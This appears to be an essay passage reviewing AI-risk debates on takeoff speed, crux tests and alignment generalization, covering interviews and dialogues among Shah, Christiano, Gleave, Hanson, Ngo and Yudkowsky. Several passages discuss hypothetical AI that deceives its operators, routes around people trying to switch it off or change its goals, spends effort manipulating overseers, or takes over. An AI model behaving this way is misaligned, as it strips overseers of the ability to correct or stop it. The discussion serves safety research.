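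Two of Christiano's other arguments also have nothing to do with speed. One is that few things can each reduce the future's value by 10%, because a hundred independent threats of that size would leave only 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of it. This limits how many such threats there can be, but it doesn't show whether AI is one of them. The other is a reply to the claim that only a tiny fraction of possible AI systems have good goals. He pointed out that only a tiny fraction of possible programs do your taxes, yet programmers still manage to find them.

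Shah had a more technical doubt about the classic arguments. In those arguments, an AI is usually a general intelligence with a separate goal plugged into it, so the wrong goal makes all of its intelligence dangerous. Shah expected training to produce something more like a person, a mixture of learned habits that doesn't divide neatly into goals and intelligence. People change their goals fairly often, so he thought such an AI might be easier to correct. He conceded that this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for doom and wasn't a positive argument for safety.

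Gleave put rough weights on his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), which makes his the easiest case to sort:

| Gleave's reason for optimism | Weight | Does it need gradual progress? |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments that AI threatens humanity are unconvincing | 40% | Mostly not |
| AI researchers will solve the problems in the course of their work | 20% | Yes |
| More people will work on safety as advanced AI gets closer | 15–20% | Yes |
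| The hardest version of the problem is unlikely | 10% | Partly |
| Better AI techniques will make the problems easier | 5% | Yes |

The rest was for things he hadn't thought of. About half of his optimism would therefore mostly hold even if takeoff were sudden. His main complaint was that people jump from "this AI is superintelligent" to "everyone dies". The AI would have to outsmart all of humanity, not just one person, and it would start without property or legal protection, against people who know how it works. Takeoff speed still matters a little, because an AI that improves very suddenly gives people less time to use these advantages.

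Some of the reasons are hard to sort by whether they depend on takeoff speed. Shah expected more capable AI to become easier to understand, because it would learn concepts that humans also use. Researchers might, for example, find a part of the network that responds when one person in a conversation is deceiving another. That could be true at any speed, but Long suggested that it wouldn't help much if an AI became superintelligent within a week, and Shah agreed that researchers would then be in trouble. Shah's point about incentives is similarly hard to sort. A country can threaten its enemy with nuclear weapons and hope to survive, but an AI that kills everyone also kills its makers, so he expected AI developers to take fewer risks. This argument works only if developers believe in the danger, and early failures are most likely to convince them.

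### The crux test

Shah is the only one of the four whose interview supplies the number that the crux test needs. He called slow takeoff "definitely a crux". If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, "maybe more". So becoming certain of such a jump would move him from about 10% to 70%. His two figures also limit how likely he can have thought the jump was:

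0.10 = P(jump) × 0.70 + P(no jump) × P(catastrophe | no jump)

Even if he saw no danger at all without a jump, P(jump) could be at most 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%.

The 60-point shift probably overstates the effect of speed alone. Shah said that in a world with a fast takeoff "lots of things are weird" and he wouldn't understand it, so part of the 70% reflects lost confidence in his other beliefs. He also trusted this number less than most of his others. The fast takeoff he imagined was a sudden leap in ability. A short takeoff in small steps worried him much less, which is why he preferred the word "gradual" to "slow".

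Christiano gave no estimate conditional on a jump, and he didn't mention takeoff speed among his reasons. But in his 2018 essay he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If he still believed that, and expected to lose only 10% of the future's value overall, the expected loss after a fast takeoff could be at most 30%. Becoming certain of a fast takeoff would raise his expected loss by at most 20 points, much less than Shah's shift. The comparison is loose, because Christiano defines a fast takeoff by economic growth and a one-week leap is more extreme.

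He said he would come close to MIRI's pessimism if the problem were too hard to solve and there were no better way to convince people than MIRI already had. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could prevent more convincing evidence from appearing, so takeoff speed matters to him indirectly.

Gleave gave no conditional estimate either. He thought it 60–70% likely that advanced AI, if built, would pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety work. He hoped such work would lower this to 30–40%, or 10–20% at best. These are chances that AI is dangerous, not chances of catastrophe, so they aren't directly comparable with Shah's 10%. Gleave also gave about 10% to the world MIRI describes, where he thought there was probably nothing to be done, and 20–30% to one where people solve the problem by default. When Bergal asked what evidence would change his mind, he mentioned an arms race, better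 arguments, and signs that training can produce systems with goals of their own. He did not mention faster takeoff.

Hanson put the chance of a sudden, local takeoff below 1% in 2008 and the chance of doom below 1% in 2024. These estimates don't show how dangerous he thinks a sudden takeoff would be, because someone could give both numbers whether they thought it meant certain death or no harm at all.

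### One premise or four

According to Bergal, all the interviewees seemed to expect AI to develop without a discontinuity. Shah found the same agreement in his newsletter summary of the four interviews, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from Longtermists*. Their optimism may therefore be less reassuring to readers who expect a discontinuity.

Suppose four people each have an argument that rules out catastrophe if its premise is true, and each premise has a 70% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four arguments fail is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. If all four arguments depend on the same premise, that chance is 30%. If two of the people also each have a separate argument with a 50% chance of working, the chance that every argument fails is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but the last case looks most like the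 interviews. If the shared premise were false, Christiano and Gleave could keep much of their optimism, while Shah would lose most of his.

The four also weren't fully independent sources for the premise. Gleave quoted Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff from memory, and Shah worked at the same centre as Gleave. Bergal asked Gleave about takeoff speed as one of two "classic axes" on which opinions differ, but he had already said he saw little reason to expect a discontinuity. Hanson had reached his view from economics more than a decade earlier.

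The four agreed on little, though none expected a single system to leap far ahead of everything before it. But Gleave thought the world economy might well double in six months before it had doubled in two years, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's kind of definition. He thought a jump was least implausible if many narrow systems, each good at one thing, became far more powerful once someone combined them. Even then, he said, people could probably fill in for the missing pieces beforehand. Hanson forecast in 2008 that the whole economy would speed up enormously together. In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, Bergal reports that Hanson also thought human-level AI was a century or more away, and she suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who wanted to work on AI risk now.

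A gradual takeoff helps only if people act on the warnings it gives, and the optimists were less united on whether people would. Shah trusted AI researchers to fix problems properly. Gleave expected them to try, but complained that the field seemed "almost obsessed" with flashy results and paid too little attention to reliability. Bergal had the impression that MIRI's researchers disagreed with the optimists on this as well as on speed, and that they expected companies to hack around problems and redeploy.

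### Shah and Leahy, 2022

In December 2022 Shah, by then at DeepMind, discussed these questions with Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture. Jimenez (2023) published a summary and transcript as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Leahy said discontinuities were a core difficulty of alignment, meaning that an AI's abilities would grow rapidly while its behaviour moved far from what people wanted. Such an AI might seem to have learned to help humans, until it became clever enough to consider hooking everyone up to "super heroin". If it became that clever quickly, nobody would have seen the flaw in advance.

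Leahy didn't think the AI had to deceive anyone, so his argument depends on speed more than the treacherous turn does. An AI that hides its goals can surprise people after years of gradual progress, but one that doesn't hide them will surprise people only if it becomes dangerous before they have seen how it behaves. In 2019 Shah had said that without deception, people would simply switch the AI off.

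Shah accepted most of Leahy's premises. He agreed that AI would become more capable and that its goals might, but wouldn't necessarily, fail to carry over to new situations. He asked why the change should be sharp. Leahy replied that people have enough reason to worry if they can't rule out a sharp change and it would be catastrophic. That is true, but it doesn't justify a high estimate of doom. Using Shah's 2019 estimate of a 70% chance of doom if the change is sharp, a 5% chance of a sharp change adds only 3.5 percentage points to the risk.

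Leahy also gave a reason to think a jump was likely. He said that humanity had gone from farming to space travel extremely quickly, thanks to larger brains, then culture and tools, and then better methods of reasoning, and that AI could gain from all three without a biological limit on brain size. But human brains have barely changed in the past thousand years, so the recent acceleration came from accumulated knowledge, and people living through it saw many intermediate stages. This history supports rapid progress better than it supports a jump that nobody sees coming.

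Conjecture held similar discussions with other organisations that month. Christiano talked to Conjecture researcher Gabriel Alfour. According to Conjecture's summary, Alfour was pessimistic because AI companies were racing each other, alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and there was too little time to get better at it. A gradual takeoff would ease the shortage of time but not necessarily the other two problems.

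### Where the four stand now

Hanson has changed least, as his 2024 estimate shows. Gleave now runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* describes him as cautiously optimistic. He favours several layers of protection at once, and suggests that fully autonomous AI able to outcompete people might not arrive until around 2040. Christiano sounds more alarmed than in 2019, since he now wants developers to slow down until they are able to brake later.

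Shah leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he still disputed the view that AI will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort. But he also said it is hard to fix one thing in a system like Gemini, Google's main AI model, because it has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can affect the others in ways his colleagues "totally did not anticipate". His optimism in 2019 had depended on researchers correcting problems as they appeared, and that work looks slower than he had made it sound.

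## Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021

In 2019 Shah hoped that researchers would fix the failures of weak AI systems before strong ones arrived. In September 2021 Richard Ngo raised a related hope with Yudkowsky, that AI systems might do most of the alignment research before any of them became dangerous. Their argument about this was the first in a series of written conversations that MIRI arranged with researchers from other groups.

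The conversations took place on Discord, a chat service. Soares moderated, and others read and commented. Ngo and Yudkowsky held long sessions on 5, 8 and 14 September, and between sessions Ngo wrote summaries for Yudkowsky to correct. Yudkowsky then debated takeoff speeds with Christiano, and the series ended in November with a conversation between Yudkowsky and Shah. Cotra, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, the researchers Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, also took part. MIRI published the logs with very little editing, so readers can follow Ngo and Yudkowsky as they try to find where they disagree.

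### Saving the world with a narrow AI

Yudkowsky expected that, once AGI was possible, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. After that, someone careless would get it and scale it up until it killed everyone. One of the early groups would therefore have to use its AGI to stop all the others, which Yudkowsky called a *pivotal act*. His example, in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, was to build self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He used it to show how drastic the act would have to be. He said the act he actually had in mind was easier to do safely but just as unacceptable politically.

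Ngo suggested a gentler act, having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him. He thought AI might understand the world much better than humans and still be much less *agentic*, meaning less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods.

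Ngo's clearest example was an AI that learns only to prove theorems. He thought it could become far better at this than any human without having any goals outside mathematics. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks and showed little sign of pursuing goals.

Yudkowsky replied that you can't train a system to drive red cars well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skill. He thought that solving hard new problems also uses one skill, searching for actions whose results score highly, whether the result is a proof or a coup. He called this *consequentialism* (the word means something else in ethics). Even a cat has some of it, because wherever a mouse runs, the cat finds movements that end in catching it. He added that humans can prove theorems although they didn't evolve to do so.

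Ngo doubted that evolution was a good guide to AI development. A human genome can't carry what someone's parents learned, so each child has to relearn it, and evolution favoured people who could learn almost anything. AI training has no such bottleneck. Our ancestors also had to survive and compete with each other, whereas an AI might spend its whole training answering questions. Human ambition might therefore come more from our evolutionary history than from our intelligence. Because evolution hardly selected for scientific ability, Ngo expected it to be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of talent for science than one with the same level of talent for conquest.

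Yudkowsky accepted more of this than his comparison with cars suggests. If aliens promised to save humanity in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he would try to build a system that memorised a huge number of shallow proof patterns and searched through them. He thought this might work. He also thought that an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

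His main objection was that no theorem would save the world. Alignment research differs from theorem-proving in ways he thought mattered. People have to understand and judge the answer, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which is a kind of planning.

### Leaving something out

Ngo kept looking for something developers could leave out of a capable system. He imagined an AI that runs experiments well for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were a sensible precaution but doubted they would hold. He noted that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could handle about 4,000, and said another factor of ten wouldn't surprise him. If Ngo's agent could exceed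 its training a hundredfold, training it on day-long tasks might let it stay coherent for a hundred days. But reading a longer passage is a much smaller step than pursuing a goal for months, so the example shows only that a system can exceed the limits of its training.

Ngo next proposed an AI that only describes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer, but that the AI would produce the same dangerous plans if its hypothetical situation were the actual world, because a plan that reliably works has to deal with anything in its way, including people. Soares compared this to hitting a small, distant target with a laser, where the plan must refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there is a mirror. Fog stands for people who try to switch the AI off, and mirrors for people who try to change its goals.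 Developers want *corrigibility*, meaning that the AI lets them correct or stop it, so they need a plan that overcomes all interference except their own.

The analogy explains why corrigibility might not appear by itself. It is a weaker argument that developers can't train corrigibility, since engineers often build powerful machines with reliable off switches. Yudkowsky would reply that those machines don't search for ways around the switch.

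Ngo then asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky said 1% would be lethal in a system that designs molecular machines. The amount of thinking matters more than the proportion. One percent of a day's worth of human thinking is about 15 minutes, but 1% of a thousand years' worth is ten years of thinking about the operators.

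Ngo asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold 2 already did safely. Yudkowsky said that if the design work took no new kind of thinking, people could perhaps save the world with an equally safe successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, but he listed a narrow engineering AI of this kind among the more plausible "miracles" that might save humanity.

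Ngo made his positive case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a document dated 25 September. He observed that AI had already met several of its "grand challenges" with systems that were very far from general. He expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research, and he favoured rewarding agents for doing well on bounded tasks, probably with humans judging the results. AlphaFold supports his view, but it learned from a large collection of known protein structures. Alignment research has no comparable data, and people often disagree about whether a proposed solution works.

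### From planning to sudden gains

At the end of the second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one abstraction, recursive self-improvement, in 2008 and was now making the same mistake with consequentialism. The session of 14 September began with this criticism.

Yudkowsky conceded that AI had advanced much further without improving itself than he had expected. In 2008 hardly anyone talked about getting results by using ten thousand chips on a problem. He said he had concentrated on his strongest reply to Hanson and missed a more boring way for AI to advance quickly. But he had only ever claimed that self-improvement would carry AGI far beyond the human level, and he still believed it.

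Ngo answered that one surprise had made self-improvement less important to the story, so another might do the same to consequentialism. He asked what new predictions expected utility theory had made. In this theory, agents weigh each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much they want it. Yudkowsky thought that training for hard tasks pushes a system towards this pattern, because systems that depart from it waste resources. For example, someone might trade five apples for a cup, the cup for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. They lose an apple each round, so training that penalises the loss will gradually remove the habit.

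Yudkowsky offered only everyday predictions, such as that people want some things more than others and look for ways around rules that stop them making money. Ngo thought these too obvious to count for much. He expected a deep theory to apply in surprising places, as probability theory does in the many uses of the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans are the only two known general optimizers, so people have to reason from what they already know about those.

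Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. He already agreed that humans plan. He wanted to know how much general planning ability an AI needs before it can do useful research, and everyday facts about human choices don't settle that. Yudkowsky also said several times that he couldn't fully explain how he knew, and that people would need exercises he hadn't worked out how to write. Yudkowsky may have been right, but this gave Ngo little reason to change his mind. Hanson had made a similar complaint in 2008.

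Soares then described the disagreement in terms of speed. He said Yudkowsky expected humanity not to spend long in a "half-capable" period, between systems that memorise shallow patterns and laser-like planners. Much of Ngo's hope lay in that period, when people could learn practical alignment and perhaps use the half-capable systems to save the world. Yudkowsky thought such systems couldn't, for example, put two strawberries on a plate that were identical down to their cells. He expected that the first AI able to do this would also be able to end the world. A safe way to make the strawberries might exist, but he expected it to come later.

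Ngo and Yudkowsky expected very different things in the years before AGI could destroy the world. Yudkowsky expected less than five years, and perhaps much less, between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would do so if someone turned it up. Ngo thought people might first see a century's worth of change within a decade and become ten times richer. He expected governments to then take AGI much more seriously, perhaps after some alarming accidents. Yudkowsky was less certain than he sounded, and said he would have no right to complain if weak AI transformed the economy first. Two months later he added that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using such systems.

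At the end of the session, Ngo said the crux had, "to a surprising extent, hinged on this question of takeoff speeds", and he asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay.

### The shape of the space of minds

Tallinn commented on the logs on 18 September. He wrote that the "main crux" seemed to be "the topology of the space of cognitive systems" and what this implied about takeoff. He pictured Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", into which any AI falls once it gets close enough to the edge. Yudkowsky broadly accepted the picture, though he thought an AI might slide towards the edge for months or even a couple of years. He didn't expect the fall itself to take years. Tallinn thought the other side might accept that the pit exists but expect a slow, messy descent with many chances to steer.

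Tallinn questioned how steep the pit could be, since humans seem to have stood at its edge for about 100,000 years without falling in, and AI took decades to go from weak human to superhuman play at board games. Yudkowsky said the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. An AI that jumped from far below the best humans to far above them would skip the level at which a top human could still win a game.

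Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about takeoff speed followed mostly from their disagreement about what general intelligence is. If one general skill is behind science, engineering and conquest, systems without it will achieve little, and a system that acquires it will become capable of all three at about the same time. If they require separate skills, useful narrow systems will probably come before general ones.

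Ngo and Yudkowsky could agree about takeoff speed and still disagree about the danger. If takeoff lasts ten years but any AI good enough to help with alignment is also good at deceiving its operators, Ngo's plan would fail despite the extra time. If takeoff lasts three months but starts with a narrow system that can do years of alignment research in a week, his plan might work, although people would have little time to check the results before relying on them. Ngo's optimism depends on the order in which abilities arrive, and a slow takeoff helps mainly by making a safe order more likely and giving people time to use it.

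Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky gave estimates for fast and slow takeoffs, but in their log of 14 September, Yudkowsky gave two figures that help with the crux test. He put the chance that a "miracle" would save humanity below 10%. He also said people would be "VASTLY safer" if only two actors could ever build AGI, but he still wouldn't put their chance of survival above 50%. Two such actors could take as long as they agreed to. So the extra time that people hope to get from a slow takeoff would improve Yudkowsky's estimate, but he would still expect catastrophe at least as often as not.

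Slow takeoff had been a crux for Shah in 2019. In a comment of 21 September 2021, he said Yudkowsky's argument that regulation would hold back economic growth moved him somewhat towards expecting a fast takeoff as Christiano defines it, but he wasn't sure how much it changed his estimate of doom. This is consistent with his earlier view, which was about a sudden leap in ability, whereas Christiano's definition also counts a takeoff as fast if laws keep useful AI out of the economy until late.

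Yudkowsky objected to the search for one central point. In a note at the start of the logs, he asked readers not to report anything as his "main idea", because he argues about whatever the other person finds hard to accept. He had discussed self-improvement with Hanson, who doubted that AI could suddenly become much more capable, and consequentialism with later critics, who doubted that capable AI would be hard to align. He said he would have been explaining something else if Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses most of these worries, had been leading the effective altruism movement. This account fits his 2008 statement to Hanson that he feared even a global takeoff. It also suggests that speed was prominent in that debate partly because of Hanson's doubts.

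In a later log, Ngo asked whether the shallow patterns that GPT-3 had memorised were evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky answered that they were some evidence for a similar view, which he attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn described this view as pattern matching at every level of abstraction, so that GPT-3 lacked only power. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that making such models larger would not be enough to produce AGI. Later language models are far better at mathematics and programming, which favours Amodei's view. But companies also trained them by trial and error to solve problems, so their success doesn't show that size alone was enough.

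### Why alignment might not carry over

The series ended with an exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky from 6 to 14 November, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). They discussed why alignment might *generalize* less readily than capabilities. A trait generalizes if it persists in situations unlike those of training.

In September, Yudkowsky had already given reasons to expect this. He argued that training a system hard for one thing gives it traits that only happened to accompany that thing during training. Evolution selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants, for example, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't understand the idea of genetic fitness, whereas an AI could understand obedience. He thought rewarding obedience over a large amount of data might make it about as strong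 as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he considered an obedience drive of that strength a good starting point.

Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to train an AI to want paperclips than to be obedient, because a simple goal works in any situation if the AI is good at finding ways to reach it. He contrasted a hunter-gatherer, who can adapt to almost anything, with a book of regulations, which would need an unmanageable number of rules to do as well. The comparison is less effective against Ngo's proposal, because an AI that understands obedience could work out what it requires in a new case without a rule for every case. The AI would still need the right goal, so Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that training may not produce the goal people intended.

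Shah summarised Yudkowsky's case in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). The case begins with the claims that people will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or carries out a pivotal act, and that both require plans with enormous effects. These claims don't depend on how long the improvement takes.

Later in 2022, Soares named this worry the *sharp left turn* in his essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He guessed that at some point an AI would begin to generalize far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its good behaviour until then would turn out to be shallow and would fail to generalize along with its abilities. He compared this with human evolution. Apes eat and mate because of instincts that served their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they didn't adopt the goal of spreading them. They kept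 pursuing the same pleasures, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares expected this difference because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. An AI that learns to plan well in one field has therefore learned much of what it needs in others. But those lessons apply equally to an AI that wants to help people and one that wants paperclips, so learning them doesn't push an AI towards the right goal.

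The sharp left turn is mainly a claim about which traits generalize. "Sharp" refers to the system's change of direction when its abilities begin to spread to new fields, and this change could take a week or several years. A long turn would be less dangerous if alignment failed visibly in one field while the AI was still weak in others, because developers could then retrain it. Evolution never retrained humans in this way. Yudkowsky expected developers to train away the visible signs and mistake this for success. In that case, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about what the AI would do once it could get away with more.

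## Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021, and the bets they made

At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky wrote comments on Christiano's essay on 14 September 2021, and that evening Christiano joined him on Discord. Yudkowsky had written that people who find such essays convincing keep getting "caught flatfooted" by AI. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on 2025. They argued past midnight, continued the next week with Cotra, and returned to the subject in October and November.

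Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 debate looking for events, short of the end of the world, that one of them expected and the other didn't, but they found very few.

### Two forecasts

Christiano expected AI to become useful by small steps in one industry after another. His example in Yudkowsky and Christiano was coding assistants, which would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. He thought that when AI eventually contributed about as much to AI research as people did, its contribution would be doubling about once a year. He saw no reason for it to be doubling every ten seconds at that point.

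He sketched what might follow, with AI doubling the speed of the entire field of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals after the first doubling add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. So even this gradual takeoff leaves people only about a year after AI first doubles the speed of research, though they would have seen it coming for much longer.

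Christiano also estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected this to eventually reach something more like trillions. He thought nobody in such a crowded field could repeat what DeepMind had done in Go, where it put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

Yudkowsky answered, as he had in his comments, that regulation would mostly stop AI from having these effects. He gave the example of e-gold, an early digital currency. A slightly better version would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, so progress required inventing Bitcoin, which governments couldn't easily stop. He thought most industries were like this. The company that ended the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car, with regulatory approval still a few years away.

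Christiano listed things that AI could improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and thought it unlikely that every country would forbid all of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that every developed country rejects open borders, which shows that rich countries can share an expensive policy for decades. But the same countries have mostly let software companies sell whatever they like, and much of AI's early value was always likely to come from software.

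### The mainstream or a neglected corner

The next day Yudkowsky described what he took to be the central assumption of Christiano's essay, a world without "secrets". The investor Peter Thiel uses that word for things that people could find out but few yet know, and says innovators need to believe in them. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining that everyone knows which research leads to AGI and that many companies have already invested in it. He gave the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison, saying that if investors had had perfect foresight, vaccine factories would have been ready on the first day.

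They tested this on a real case in November (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). A new system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. By one estimate, the best version of DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, would have needed four times as much. Yudkowsky said that if the result was as large as it looked, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI.

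Christiano wasn't very surprised. He guessed that progress on this benchmark had been about fourfold and then twofold in the previous two years, so another fourfold gain fitted the pattern. Few people had worked on the problem, and combining two published methods would already have given a large improvement. The result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had previously tried hard at the same thing and failed. In that case he might have given a new team of similar size a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

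Yudkowsky replied that if neglected problems allow big jumps, AGI might come from one of them. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI emerging from the profitable mainstream. Christiano agreed that "something like that" was a "load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

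This is one of the most useful exchanges in the series because it isolates a claim that can be tested against events. So far, events favour Christiano. The most capable systems of 2026 descend from the language models that every large AI company was already building, and tens of billions of dollars went into them well before they could do most of a programmer's work. But the assumption concerns the system that eventually becomes dangerous, and Yudkowsky could still say that nobody has built it yet.

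### Why they couldn't agree on a test

Christiano usually measured importance in money. He argued that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky didn't expect such products because he thought regulation would stop them. Christiano said this was the main thing he learned from the first conversation, and that it ruled out most of the easy ways to test their disagreement. The ideas that divided them were Yudkowsky's "core of generality" and the point where self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. Christiano called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but neither man could name a consequence that people would see much before the end of the world.

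They also differed in how confidently they forecast anything. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if coding AI stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Christiano thought dramatic surprises were rare, and he wanted credit for saying so in advance. He suggested looking for events that Yudkowsky thought 20% likely and he thought 5% likely. If five such events were independent and none happened, that result would have had a probability of 0.95^5, or 77%, on Christiano's view and 0.8^5, or 33%, on Yudkowsky's, so observers should shift their odds towards Christiano by a factor of about 2.4. Yudkowsky felt that someone who expects a narrower range of futures than other people do should publish his forecasts, without needing an opponent.

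Readers of the first log found another obstacle. One commenter argued that GPT-3 had arrived only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard test of how well models predict text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that hardly anyone cares about that score, and that GPT-3 astonished people because it could learn new tasks from a few examples. Nobody, Gwern added, had worked out in advance at what score that ability would appear. Yudkowsky agreed, and expected that even as the world ended there might be smooth underlying trends that somebody could point to afterwards. Christiano thought this was unfair, because he was willing to predict revenue, jobs and practical benchmarks as well as text-prediction scores.

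They also misread each other. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a training run that large until after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

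Growth was the one large subject on which they clearly disagreed. In comments on his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a 25% chance that automation would push real growth above 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of 10% growth multiply output by only 1.46, so this is a milder event than the four-year doubling in his definition of a slow takeoff. The payout was a problem because, unless Yudkowsky waited until 2045, he could win only once the world was visibly about to end. Christiano had already joked about this in 2021, and when Yudkowsky said there was a tiny value in being declared right six months before the end, Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

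### What would change if they agreed about speed

Yudkowsky repeatedly granted Christiano's forecasts and said they made no difference. He said "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES" about a four-year doubling of world output, and gave the same answer about a company that earns a fortune for six months from a superhuman translator. The next day he granted nearly all of Christiano's picture, a world without secrets in which dozens of companies move towards AGI by small improvements and know where they are going, but he thought everybody would still die.

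Christiano's worry didn't depend on speed either, at least as he explained it that month. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asked whether he was more worried about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said yes, partly because AI would probably be a much bigger part of the economy, and partly because alignment is a problem at any speed. He thought it was easy to lose control of the future by creating competitors with different goals, whereas killing everyone with a pathogen takes deliberate, competent malice and can fail in many ways. He called this worry "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more useful.

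Yudkowsky was the one who connected the danger to speed. He thought much of the threat came from AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". This was consistent with his indifference to a four-year doubling, because he cared about whether there was a point after which people could no longer correct the AI, not how much the economy grew beforehand. An AI could pass that point suddenly at the end of a ten-year boom.

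Near the end of the first conversation, Yudkowsky said that the talk of GDP was probably concealing "some kind of important crux", because caring about GDP felt alien to him. Christiano said he was fine with a crux that led to no disagreement about observable events, but that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that history had proved him right.

That settlement seems reasonable. Christiano's estimate of the danger depended somewhat on takeoff speed, and the terms of his best-known bet with Yudkowsky show roughly how much.

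### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school pupils. Contestants get six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, and a gold medal usually requires complete solutions to four or five. Researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" to build an AI that wins gold. In November 2021, in the comments on the first log, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised if an AI did this in 2024, because he suspected that theorem-proving was missing one good idea of the kind that had made AlphaGo possible.

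Christiano, who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2008, first put the chance that an AI would win gold in 2024 at about 1%. He raised his estimates after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because gold takes only four solved problems in some years and some problems suit machines. His February 2022 post gave the final terms, which required an AI that existed before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads to win gold on it under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. He and Yudkowsky dropped the challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source.

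| Event, 2022–2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | under 8% | over 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | under 4% | gave no number | No |
| AI reaches only bronze or silver | about 20%, a rough guess | gave no number | Silver-level score in 2024, outside the time limit |

Both men thought gold was unlikely, so the bet compared how much probability each had given to the outcome. Christiano treated his own probability as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of evidence, because he had given the event twice the probability. If no AI won, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

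Christiano also said beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change implies that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff. Given his overall 8% estimate for a gold medal, its probability would be roughly 13% in such a world and 6% otherwise. A gold medal would therefore be evidence for a hard takeoff, but by these estimates even someone certain of a hard takeoff should have expected no gold.

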